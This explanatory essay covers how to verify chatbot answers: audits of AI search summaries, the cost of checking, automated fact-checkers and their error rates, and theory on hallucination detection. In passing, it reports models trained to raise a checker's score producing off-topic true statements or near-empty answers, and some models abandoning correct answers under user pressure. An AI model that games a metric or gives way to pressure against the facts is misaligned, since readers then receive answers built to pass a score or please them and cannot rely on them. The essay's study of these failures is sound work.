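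*Rhyme and reason* (Illingworth and Jack, 2018) is a real paper. It describes poetry workshops with two British community groups, one for people living with mental health needs and one for asylum seekers and refugees. Participants wrote poems about environmental change, and the researchers interpreted the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about it. The researchers told participants that the analysis would use only their poems, which rules out a memory test. Illingworth confirms that the figure of 27 percent appears nowhere in the paper.

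The summary's errors need separate verdicts:

| Claim | What the paper contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The paper came out in 2019 | A publication date of January 2018 | Contradicted |
| The paper measured memory | An interpretation of poems | Contradicted |
| The paper found a gain of 27 percent | No such figure | Contradicted |
| Poetry improves memory | Nothing on the question | Not addressed |

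The last two rows differ because one claim is about the paper and the other is about the world. Poetry may well improve memory, but this paper provides no evidence either way. To keep the claim, a writer would need a study that tested people's memory.

The writer can easily correct the wrong year but has to delete the 27 percent, because there is no correct value to replace it with. Softening "proved" to "suggested" would repeat the mistake of the Delaware lawyers, who removed the quotation marks and kept the false statements.

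Illingworth asks the chatbot to give the title, author, year and link of the source for every factual statement, along with the exact sentence that supports it. This saves the reader from searching for a source to open, but it doesn't replace step 3, because the chatbot can invent both the source and the sentence.

In Illingworth's own use, invented references have almost stopped appearing, and the more common problem now is a summary that goes further than its source, for instance by reporting a correlation as a cause. Illingworth cites a 2025 study that compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts and found that most of the ten models generalised more broadly than the texts did. For 100 medical articles, summaries from three of the models were nearly five times as likely as experts' summaries to contain broad generalisations. A checker who compares only the numbers would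 miss this, so qualifiers such as "may", "in mice" or "among those who finished the course" need checking too.

The record should include the date because a correct verdict can later become wrong. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46 percent of their questions could change over time, so they tied each verdict to the day they collected the evidence. For example, a note that a 2023 news story supports "NATO has 30 members" is misleading if it omits the year.

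### When one source is enough

To check a claim about what a document contains, you need only the document. The paper in *Climate Risk Management* establishes what Illingworth and Jack studied, no matter how many web pages repeat the 27 percent figure. Likewise, a recording establishes what a speaker said, and a judgment what a court decided.

A claim about the world usually needs more evidence. A White House page can establish how the White House described its tariffs, but not whether the description was accurate. In *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) requires organisations that publish fact-checks to use the best available primary source, meaning the original document or data instead of somebody's account of it. They must also check the key parts of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one is relevant, and disclose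 any interests that might affect what a source says.

A second source adds little if it got its information from the first, as with the pages about bixonimania. Ten newspapers that print the same news agency report count as one source. To find out whether two sources are independent, a checker has to trace each back to whoever saw the event, took the measurement or wrote the document.

After a pilot study, Niwa and colleagues fixed a list of acceptable sites before they searched for evidence on the claims in their test. The list included government bodies, universities, companies and established news organisations, and excluded anonymous blogs. Fixing the list in advance stops a checker from accepting whichever page happens to agree with the answer, although a reliable site can still publish a page that is wrong.

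### Checking 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues applied much the same procedure in their audit of Google's AI Overviews, which covered 98,020 claims from 7,583 summaries, too many to check by hand. They tested only whether the pages Google cited supported each claim, so the results do not show how many claims were true.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each summary into claims. It was instructed to extract specific facts that would make sense without the rest of the summary, leave out advice and opinion, and keep any attribution. For example, if a summary reported that John Smith had given a date for a new law, the claim had to be that Smith gave that date.

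The same model then received each summary's claims with the text of the cited pages, and gave every claim one of five labels.

| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, as a cited page states |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., which the pages only implied |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024, but one cited page gives 2023 |
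| Incorrect | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the cited page describes a flight around it without entering orbit |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS, which no cited page mentions |

Xu and colleagues count the "clear" and "vague" claims, 89.0 percent of the total, as supported. Another 4.1 percent were "ambiguous" or "incorrect", meaning that the cited pages gave conflicting information about them or contradicted them. The remaining 7.0 percent are called "omitted", which is confusing because these claims were in the summary but missing from the cited pages.

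The splitting was incomplete despite the large total. Two people compared 100 summaries with the claims extracted from them. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, or about one in six. Even in the paper's own example, a summary about the American football draft listed four television channels, but the extracted claims cover only three. The audit's rates therefore describe only the extracted claims, and the missed facts could have been more or less accurate. The verdicts were more reliable, since reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 they examined.

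Good sources did not guarantee faithful claims. Science summaries cited the most credible sites of the 19 topics, but 91.8 percent of their claims had support, compared with 94.8 percent for health summaries, whose sources had lower credibility scores. A credibility score is a rating of the website and doesn't measure whether the model reported its content correctly. For example, the page about Artemis II was accurate, but the model described a flight around the Moon as an orbit. A model can also add a detail it learned in training to a paragraph otherwise drawn from excellent pages.

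Some of the unsupported claims may have had support in posts on sites such as YouTube and Facebook, which the researchers' software did not collect. If those posts supported every contradicted or unaddressed claim in the summaries that cited such sites, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0 to about 5.3 percent. Only 48 percent of claims in the "Climate" category had support, largely because weather forecasts had changed by the time the software fetched the cited pages. A person checking a live figure can reduce this problem by opening the page at once and saving a copy.

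The 89 percent support rate applies to single claims, so an answer with several claims is less likely to be fully supported. If claims were independent, an answer with ten would be fully supported about 31 percent of the time (0.89^10 ≈ 0.31), and one with 13, close to the average summary, about 22 percent of the time. The actual share of fully supported summaries was 41.9 percent. Short summaries explain some of the difference, since they have fewer claims that could lack support, but unsupported claims also tend to occur together. In 205 summaries, more than half of the claims lacked support. Someone who finds one unsupported claim in an answer therefore has reason to check the rest more closely.

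### Which claims to check first

Checking a claim pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would catch the error, *L* is the loss if the error goes unnoticed, and *C* is the cost of the check. Since a person who finds an error still has to fix it, *L* should be the extra cost of finding it late.

Suppose someone wants to use the summary of the poetry paper in a grant application. Each claim has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and a check would catch nine errors in ten. Correcting a false finding after submission would take ten hours, and correcting a wrong year would take ten minutes. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes.

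| Claim | Expected saving | Cost of the check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper found a gain of 27 percent | 0.05 × 0.9 × 600 = 27 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| The paper came out in 2019 | 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45 minutes | 2 minutes | No |
| The same year, with the paper already open | 0.45 minutes | 0.1 minutes | Yes |

The finding is worth checking unless its chance of being wrong is below about 0.4 percent (2 ÷ 540). The year isn't worth a separate search, but checking it takes almost no time once the paper is open. It therefore makes sense to group claims by source, start with the source for the claim that would do the most harm if wrong, and check every other claim that depends on that source before closing it.

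*d* depends on what the checker does. Confirming that a paper exists would not have caught any of the 27 percent. Even careful readers sometimes disagree. When Niwa and colleagues gave two more people the passages behind 50 verdicts, both agreed with the original verdict 94 percent of the time.

The time a check takes depends on the task. The three professional Japanese annotators in that study each took about three minutes per claim, at $2.50 per check, so having all three check each claim took nine minutes and cost $7.50. Annotators for *MUCH* (2025), a test of made-up content in several languages, checked roughly 350 claims an hour, or about one every ten seconds. They only had to label each claim correct or incorrect, while the Japanese annotators looked through up to ten web pages and recorded the passage they relied on. An ordinary reader would likely need more than three minutes, because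 software had already found those pages for the annotators.

At three minutes a claim, an average answer in the Japanese study would take about 34 minutes to check in full. Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and checking just those would take less than nine minutes. It makes sense to start with these central claims because an error there does more damage, but they were no more likely to be wrong than the supporting details. Among the claims that the annotators could settle, about 22 percent of each group were false. That rate is high partly because the questions came from misinformation and the models were old.

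A side detail can still be important to check. One question in the study was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. The chatbot wrongly answered that there was normally a fee, and added that the number to call was 119. The number wasn't needed to answer the question, but a wrong one could lead to a death. A checker should rank claims by what could happen if they were wrong and somebody acted on them.

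The hardest quantity to estimate is *p*. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, describes a lawyer who must decide what to check in a draft without any evidence of where the tool tends to fail on that kind of task. Gathering that evidence takes a lot of work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. When an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to undo if missed, that rate is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or an error in about 0.85 percent of drafts. To be 95 percent confident that a model is below that rate, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

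### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Even automated checking now costs far more than producing the text. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test that uses AI-written misinformation, the cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, while checking it with a fact-checking program cost over 20 cents, mostly for web searches.

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that lawyers gain little from AI because their duty not to mislead the court requires them to check its work by hand, which takes up whatever time it saves in drafting. Yuvaraj presents this as a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), and did not measure anyone's time.

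A reply in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that lawyers have always checked the work of junior colleagues and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. The first point is fair, since only the extra checking counts against the tool. But a reader's comment below the article points out that some of the checking is new. Textbooks rarely cite cases that don't exist, and proving that a case doesn't exist can take longer than reading a real one.

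OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested models on professional tasks from many occupations. Experts estimated that a task took them 404 minutes on average. Reviewing a model's version took them 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster than an expert would. But if the expert reviewed every version, and redid the task whenever the model's work was worse than a human's, the whole process was only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. With GPT-4o, the same process took longer than working without AI.

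Reviewing a result takes 109 minutes and a usable one saves 404, so a model has to produce a usable result at least 27 percent of the time (109 ÷ 404) for the expert to save any time. GPT-5 did so 39 percent of the time and GPT-4o 12.5 percent. Newer models should do better, but the time spent on review still limits the speed-up. Lijo calculates that it could not have exceeded 3.6 times even if GPT-5's work had never needed redoing.

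The calculation understates the model's usefulness in one way, because it assumes that an expert starts again whenever a human's version was better. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing entries, they most often chose "acceptable but subpar", which means many of the entries needed only minor repairs or none. The calculation also overstates the model's usefulness, because it leaves out the damage done when a disastrous mistake gets past the reviewer.

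Yuvaraj's conclusion therefore holds for some but not all tasks and models. It is most likely to hold when a reader must reopen every source to check a text that would have been quick to write. A chatbot is more likely to save time on a long report that draws on three documents than on a page with thirty citations.

Skipping the check makes AI look faster than it is. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks it, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts it after reading it through and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes, but somebody will have to deal with the wrong figures when they come to light. If the tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with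 (18 ÷ 0.03).

People may also check less as errors become rarer. Illingworth worries about this, and Lijo tested something similar with an AI reviewer. When the instructions understated the drafting model's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment involved no people, so it is only weak evidence of how they would behave.

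Penalties can restore the incentive to check. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-written briefs because sanctions have made missing an error worse for them than the effort of checking. Court fines raise *L* in the formula above. The cases in Charlotin's database show that the incentive doesn't work on everyone.

### What claim-by-claim checking misses

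Checking each claim in an answer doesn't catch omissions, such as a missing exception or deadline. To find them, a checker has to decide what a full answer would contain before reading the chatbot's, as the ISD team did with voters' questions. That requires knowing the subject or reading a reliable account of it first.

A forecast can't be checked against the outcome until the date it predicts for. A checker can confirm that a central bank predicted 2 percent inflation for next year, and can look at how accurate its past predictions were, but neither check shows that the forecast will come true. A careful editor would say who made the forecast and when, changing "inflation will be 2 percent" to "the bank predicted in November that inflation would be 2 percent".

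Other facts have no source that the checker can reach. The annotators in the Japanese study could not settle 29.2 percent of the claims, although they had more than nine pages per claim on average. One unsettled claim was that the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was born at 21:03. Another was about a private agreement described by unnamed insiders. Some evidence exists but is behind a paywall or in an archive, and the annotators did not use pages that required a login or payment. "Not addressed" is the honest verdict in such cases. A writer can then leave the claim out or tell readers that it is unconfirmed.

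Claims that something did not happen are hard to check for a related reason. Niwa and colleagues accepted the claim that Japan's weather agency had not announced extreme heat from April 2024 because none of the pages they had collected mentioned such an announcement. This is reasonable for an agency that publishes all its announcements. But finding no mention of complaints would be weak evidence that a company had never received one, since companies rarely publish them.

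## Can software do the checking?

Software can do part of the checking. An automatic checker can compare far more claims with evidence than people can, and pick out the ones that most need a person's attention. But it also flags many sound claims and misses some false ones. How often it makes these mistakes depends largely on the evidence it uses.

| Design | How it works | What it tends to miss |
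|---|---|---|
| Compare with a document | The software judges whether a given text supports the claim | Errors in the document |
| Search, then judge | The software looks for evidence and compares the claim with what it finds | Evidence outside the search results, and false pages within them |
| Use the model's own signals | The software measures whether repeated answers agree, or how confident the model is | Errors that the model makes every time |

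### Comparing a claim with a document

The simplest kind of checker takes a claim and a text, and estimates whether the text supports the claim. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes two versions, small models such as MiniCheck, which are trained on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims, and general models that answer any yes-or-no question with a probability. Such checkers are still needed when a chatbot has the right document, because it can add claims that the document doesn't support. One leaderboard measures how often models do this when they summarise a document. In October 2026, the rates for the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models ranged from 6.5 to 19.2 percent, all higher than the 5.6 percent for GPT-4.1, which was 18 months old.

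A study of Google's medical AI Overviews shows how much a checker's errors can change a result. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google and used an open model, HallOumi, to compare the Overviews with their cited pages. HallOumi processed each page in overlapping pieces. A sentence passed if HallOumi estimated at least a 50 percent probability that some piece supported it, and a statement (a paragraph or bullet point) passed if at least half of its factual sentences did.

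Only 12,175 of the 24,060 statements could be scored. Of the rest, 4,996 were factual but had no citation, 4,271 were headings or conversational text, and 2,618 cited a page that the software couldn't read and had no support in the pages it could. HallOumi found support for 47.1 percent of the scorable statements. In one unsupported statement, Google told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, advice that was in none of the cited pages.

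To test HallOumi, people judged 100 of the statements themselves. They disagreed with it on 19, and in 16 of those they found support where HallOumi had not. It had accepted 51 of the 67 statements that people considered supported (76.1 percent) and 3 of the 33 that they considered unsupported (9.1 percent). If *s* is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should therefore accept

0.761 × *s* + 0.091 × (1 − *s*)

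of them. Setting this equal to 0.471 gives *s* ≈ 0.567, so about 57 percent of the scorable statements had support. The estimate could be anywhere from 45 to 69 percent, because it depends on only 100 human judgements.

Even the corrected figure is far below the 89 percent that Xu and colleagues found in their general audit of AI Overviews. The medical questions were harder, and the check was stricter because HallOumi compared each statement only with the pages cited for it, while Xu and colleagues used all the pages cited in the summary.

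Support from a cited page was also a poor guide to medical quality. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the summaries against criteria written by physicians, and summaries with better-supported statements scored no higher for accuracy and completeness. Most of the points they lost were for omissions, which a comparison of claims with cited pages can't detect.

The grading also suggests that a checker finds more errors when it is given specific errors to look for. GPT-4.1 passed 93.4 percent of the summaries it graded on a general criterion, that the summary contain no factually incorrect information. But 28 percent of those that passed contained an inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that physicians had listed in advance.

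### Searching for evidence and then judging

When nobody has supplied a document, the software has to find one. Two programs established the usual method of splitting a long answer into claims and scoring each. FActScore, from 2023, split biographies into short facts and reported the share supported by a reference collection. SAFE, from 2024, extended this to other subjects. It rewrote each claim so that it made sense on its own, dropped irrelevant claims and searched the web for evidence.

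By 2026, VeriScore had taken over much of this work. It extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, searches for evidence on each one and judges the claim against the results. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as its main measure of accuracy. VeriFastScore, FaStFact and ElementCheck are newer alternatives designed to reduce the cost of checking or the errors introduced by splitting text into claims. The older programs are still in use. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports results from FActScore and SAFE, both running on GPT-5.4.

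In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the balanced accuracy of their own program with that of earlier ones, all running on the small model GPT-4o mini. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported sentences that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported sentences that it rejects. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Sentences that received a verdict | Balanced accuracy on those sentences |
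|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94 | 96% | 54% |
| VeriScore | 34 | 74% | 65% |
| FaStFact | 5 | 44% | 59% |
| ElementCheck | 21 | 81% | 65% |

SAFE did the most searches and was barely better than guessing. ElementCheck needed fewer searches than VeriScore and covered more sentences, but it wasn't clearly more accurate. On 2,468 sentences that both judged, VeriScore scored 74.4 percent and ElementCheck 73.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Using a larger model raised ElementCheck's average to about 70 percent.

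VeriScore is more reliable when it accepts a claim than when it rejects one. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. The two people agreed on only 78 percent of the claims, so some were hard even for people to judge. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 percent of those it had rejected.

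The choice of evidence also changes the verdicts. When Amatya and colleagues checked claims in biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. The list of claims can also change between runs. When VeriScore split the same answers into claims twice, the two lists were identical less than half the time.

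A checker's score also becomes less useful when developers train a model to raise it. Amatya and colleagues reproduced five such training methods and found that none substantially improved on the original model. One method rewarded any claim with supporting evidence, and 36 percent of the resulting biographies contained true statements that didn't answer the question. Another encouraged very short answers. The model it produced had the highest share of supported claims in biographies, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per biography.

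Searching works best when a complete record is available to search. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), most of the models tested as legal citation checkers found more than 80 percent of nonexistent cases. Misquotations and misdescribed decisions were harder to catch. GPT-5 found more than 80 percent of them, but weaker models found only about half. No model reliably caught wrong page references, partly because the page numbers of many decisions are available only in paid databases.

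### When the verdict is "not addressed"

A checker that finds no evidence for a claim may have missed evidence that exists. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) measured how often this happens. For each of thousands of subjects, they collected a Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages, and used a model to extract facts from them. A second model, Gemma 4 26B, then judged claims against the ten most relevant passages in the collection.

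The judge confirmed only 64.1 percent of facts taken from the collection itself, with 91.2 percent confirmed for Wikipedia but only 56.2 percent for other web pages. The researchers attribute these failures mainly to searches that missed the right passage and facts that the first model had extracted badly. The judge made far fewer errors on false claims. It confirmed only 2.2 percent of Wikipedia facts that the researchers had altered, for instance by giving one person another's birth date.

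In the main test, the judge marked 24.2 percent of the 20 language models' claims "neutral," meaning that the passages didn't address them, and 11.5 percent contradicted. One neutral claim placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, a part of Kolkata, but the passages gave its location only as Kolkata. More pages would have helped with some claims, since 20 pages contained on average only 41 percent of the information in 200.

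The verdict doesn't show that a claim is true, either. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles written by a language model. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94 to 56 percent, while the share found false stayed below 2 percent. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model's claims were not false more often and that the evidence didn't cover what the model had learned. That conclusion is too generous, because a model is most likely to guess about obscure subjects. Some of the unconfirmed claims may be accurate and others made up, and the audit doesn't show which are which.

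A checker should therefore report "contradicted" and "not addressed" separately. VeriScore's score combines them, treating a true claim without retrieved evidence the same as a false one.

### Checking political claims

Claims are easiest to check when a professional has already checked them. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 claims rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it lacked enough information.

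The researchers scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings. The F1 score for a rating combines how often the model was correct when it chose that rating with the share of claims with that rating that it identified. A perfect score is 1. Without search or other help, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but the two Gemini models scored lower with search than without it and hardly ever cited a page.

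The models improved most when the researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact's articles. The best setup's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it.

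The experiment doesn't establish that, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The summaries supplied included the right one for 96 to 98 percent of the claims, so a model could score well by matching the claim to a summary and copying the rating. The gain from web search has a similar explanation, since 46 percent of the answers from GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the same claim. Software that matches claims with existing fact-checks is still useful, because old rumours often return. But the experiment gives little evidence of how well software can check a new rumour that nobody has investigated.

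Newer models are not necessarily good fact-checkers. In *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), seven commercial models had balanced accuracies (the average of their accuracy on true claims and on false claims) between 62 and 79 percent. The two lowest scorers, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled 68 to 70 percent of the true claims false. Their balanced accuracies of 62 and 63 percent imply that they also rejected more than 90 percent of the false claims, so they would seem excellent if judged only by how many falsehoods they caught.

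### How many flags are real?

A checker's usefulness also depends on how common errors are in the text. Suppose a text contains 1,000 claims and 110 of them are unsupported, which is about the rate Xu and colleagues found in AI Overviews. Suppose also that a checker catches 80 percent of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others.

| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
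| Flagged | 88 | 89 | 177 |
| Not flagged | 22 | 801 | 823 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Only half of the 177 flags point to real problems, but the checker can still save a lot of work. At three minutes per claim, a person would need about 9 hours to check the flagged claims and 50 hours to check every claim. But a person who checked only the flagged claims would never see the 22 unsupported claims that the checker missed. Those misses may be acceptable in a first draft, but not in instructions for taking a medicine.

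If a chatbot makes fewer unsupported claims and the checker stays the same, a smaller share of the checker's flags will be correct. With only 20 unsupported claims in 1,000, the checker would flag 16 of them and 98 of the 980 supported claims, so about one flag in seven would be correct. People who keep finding nothing wrong with flagged claims may stop taking the flags seriously.

At its measured error rates, HallOumi would produce a longer list. Of the original 1,000 claims, it would correctly flag about 100 of the 110 unsupported ones and wrongly flag about 213 of the others.

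### Asking the same model several times

A checker can also work without outside evidence. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, is based on the idea that a model's made-up answers vary when someone repeats the question, while answers it has learned well stay the same. When OpenAI's researchers asked a chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, and the disagreement alone would have been a good reason to distrust all three.

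Semantic entropy, a method from 2024, measures this disagreement as a number, with higher values indicating greater uncertainty in the model. According to *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), software first groups answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all groups. Ten matching answers give 0, a split of seven to three gives about 0.88, and ten different answers give about 3.32.

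A low number doesn't mean the model is right. A model that learned a widespread falsehood in training may repeat it in most of its answers, and one whose training text ended before Pope Francis died may name him as the current pope every time. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) found that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness".

These stable errors are common enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12 percent of one small model's hallucinations were identical across ten repeated answers. Stable errors are more common among answers the model gives with high confidence. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68 percent of one class of confident errors persisted through ten repetitions. In two small models, using agreement between repeated answers to tell a wrong answer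 from a right one would work only 52 to 54 percent of the time when both had a probability of at least 95 percent. Guessing would work 50 percent of the time.

Confidence measured inside the model worked somewhat better. A measure of how the model spread probability over possible next words identified the wrong answer 69 to 73 percent of the time. Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't see these probabilities and have to rely on what it writes about its confidence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's internal signals were a better guide than its stated confidence when its answers were wrong.

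### Does a second look help?

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that users should ask a chatbot to take a "second whack" at a question by looking at the evidence and sources and giving a summary. He said they "will usually get a better response the second time". Unlike repeating the question, this may prompt the chatbot to search again and find something new. NPR didn't test the advice.

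The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues. When GPT-4o mini judged sentences against ten search results, it caught only 16 percent of the unsupported ones. More material from the original search didn't help. The model caught 11 percent with 20 results and 9 percent with passages from full web pages. The researchers then had software rewrite the doubtful parts as separate claims, run a new search for each and judge again, which raised the share caught from 16 to 52 percent.

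The second look also produced more false alarms, as the share of supported sentences the checker accepted fell from 94.5 to 88.9 percent. If 110 of 1,000 sentences were unsupported, the checker would catch about 57 of them instead of 18, but it would wrongly flag about 99 supported sentences instead of 49.

This supports a version of Caulfield's advice in which the user names the doubtful claim and asks for a new search. It gives less support to a general request to look again, because the chatbot may reread the same pages. The user should also avoid suggesting that the answer is wrong, because Dutta and colleagues' experiments showed that some models abandon correct answers under pressure. Even if the second answer is good, a person has to open the source to check it.

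### Why checkers share the writer's errors

A second model may approve the first model's mistake if both learned from the same false text or use the same search results. In early 2024, a checker that searched for "bixonimania" would have found the hoax pages that had misled the chatbots.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this effect in tests where one model judged others' answers. Judges marked wrong answers correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. They therefore overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company or family. They also underestimated models more accurate than themselves, so a company that saves money by using a weak model to check a stronger one may get many false alarms.

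Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item, but this happened on 51. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the panel:

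9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Checking with several different models can still work better than checking with one. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025), many combinations of models detected hallucinations better than a single model asked repeatedly. But agreement among all the models doesn't prove that an answer is right, and checking it against a source that none of them wrote or learned from adds more than asking a tenth model.

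### What theory says about detection

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied whether software could detect hallucinations even with unlimited time and computing power. In their model, a detector is given a list of possible "worlds", each a set of true statements, but is not told which world is real. It receives true statements from the real world one at a time and can check whether the chatbot would produce any particular statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the chatbot ever produces a statement that is false in the real world.

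Researchers have proved that a detector can identify a chatbot's wrong answers only if it could also work out which of a collection of possible worlds is the real one from true statements alone. Mathematicians have known since 1980 that this is impossible for most such collections.

A made-up publisher shows why. It numbers its books 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the series may end at some number or go on forever. A chatbot will name any number as a real book. The detector sees only the numbers of real books. If it has seen 1 to 50 many times and nothing higher, it must eventually conclude that the series ends there and that the chatbot makes books up. Then number 51 appears, and it has to change its mind. An opponent who chooses the order can make this happen again after every new number, so the detector never settles. (Karbasi and colleagues use the multiples of an unknown number as their example,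 but a detector can solve that case, because the smallest number it sees will eventually be the unknown number.)

The result changes if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. If "book 51 exists" is labelled false, that one label is enough to show that the chatbot makes books up. Karbasi and colleagues proved that such labels make detection possible for every collection of worlds that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

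Neither proof measures how accurate a real checker is. One shows that no detector can be guaranteed to eventually settle on the right answer about whether a chatbot ever hallucinates, whatever order the examples come in. A checker can fail at that and still catch 80 percent of the errors in a report. The other shows that detection is possible with labelled examples, but it sets no deadline, so the detector might need more examples than anyone could collect. The detector in the theory also can't look up a particular claim, as a person or a program with a good reference source can.

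Developers should collect examples of errors as well as correct statements, to train a checker and to test it. Agnoli and colleagues could correct HallOumi's result only because people had labelled supported and unsupported statements by hand. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it judges. A company that changes its chatbot therefore needs new labelled answers, even if it keeps the same checker.
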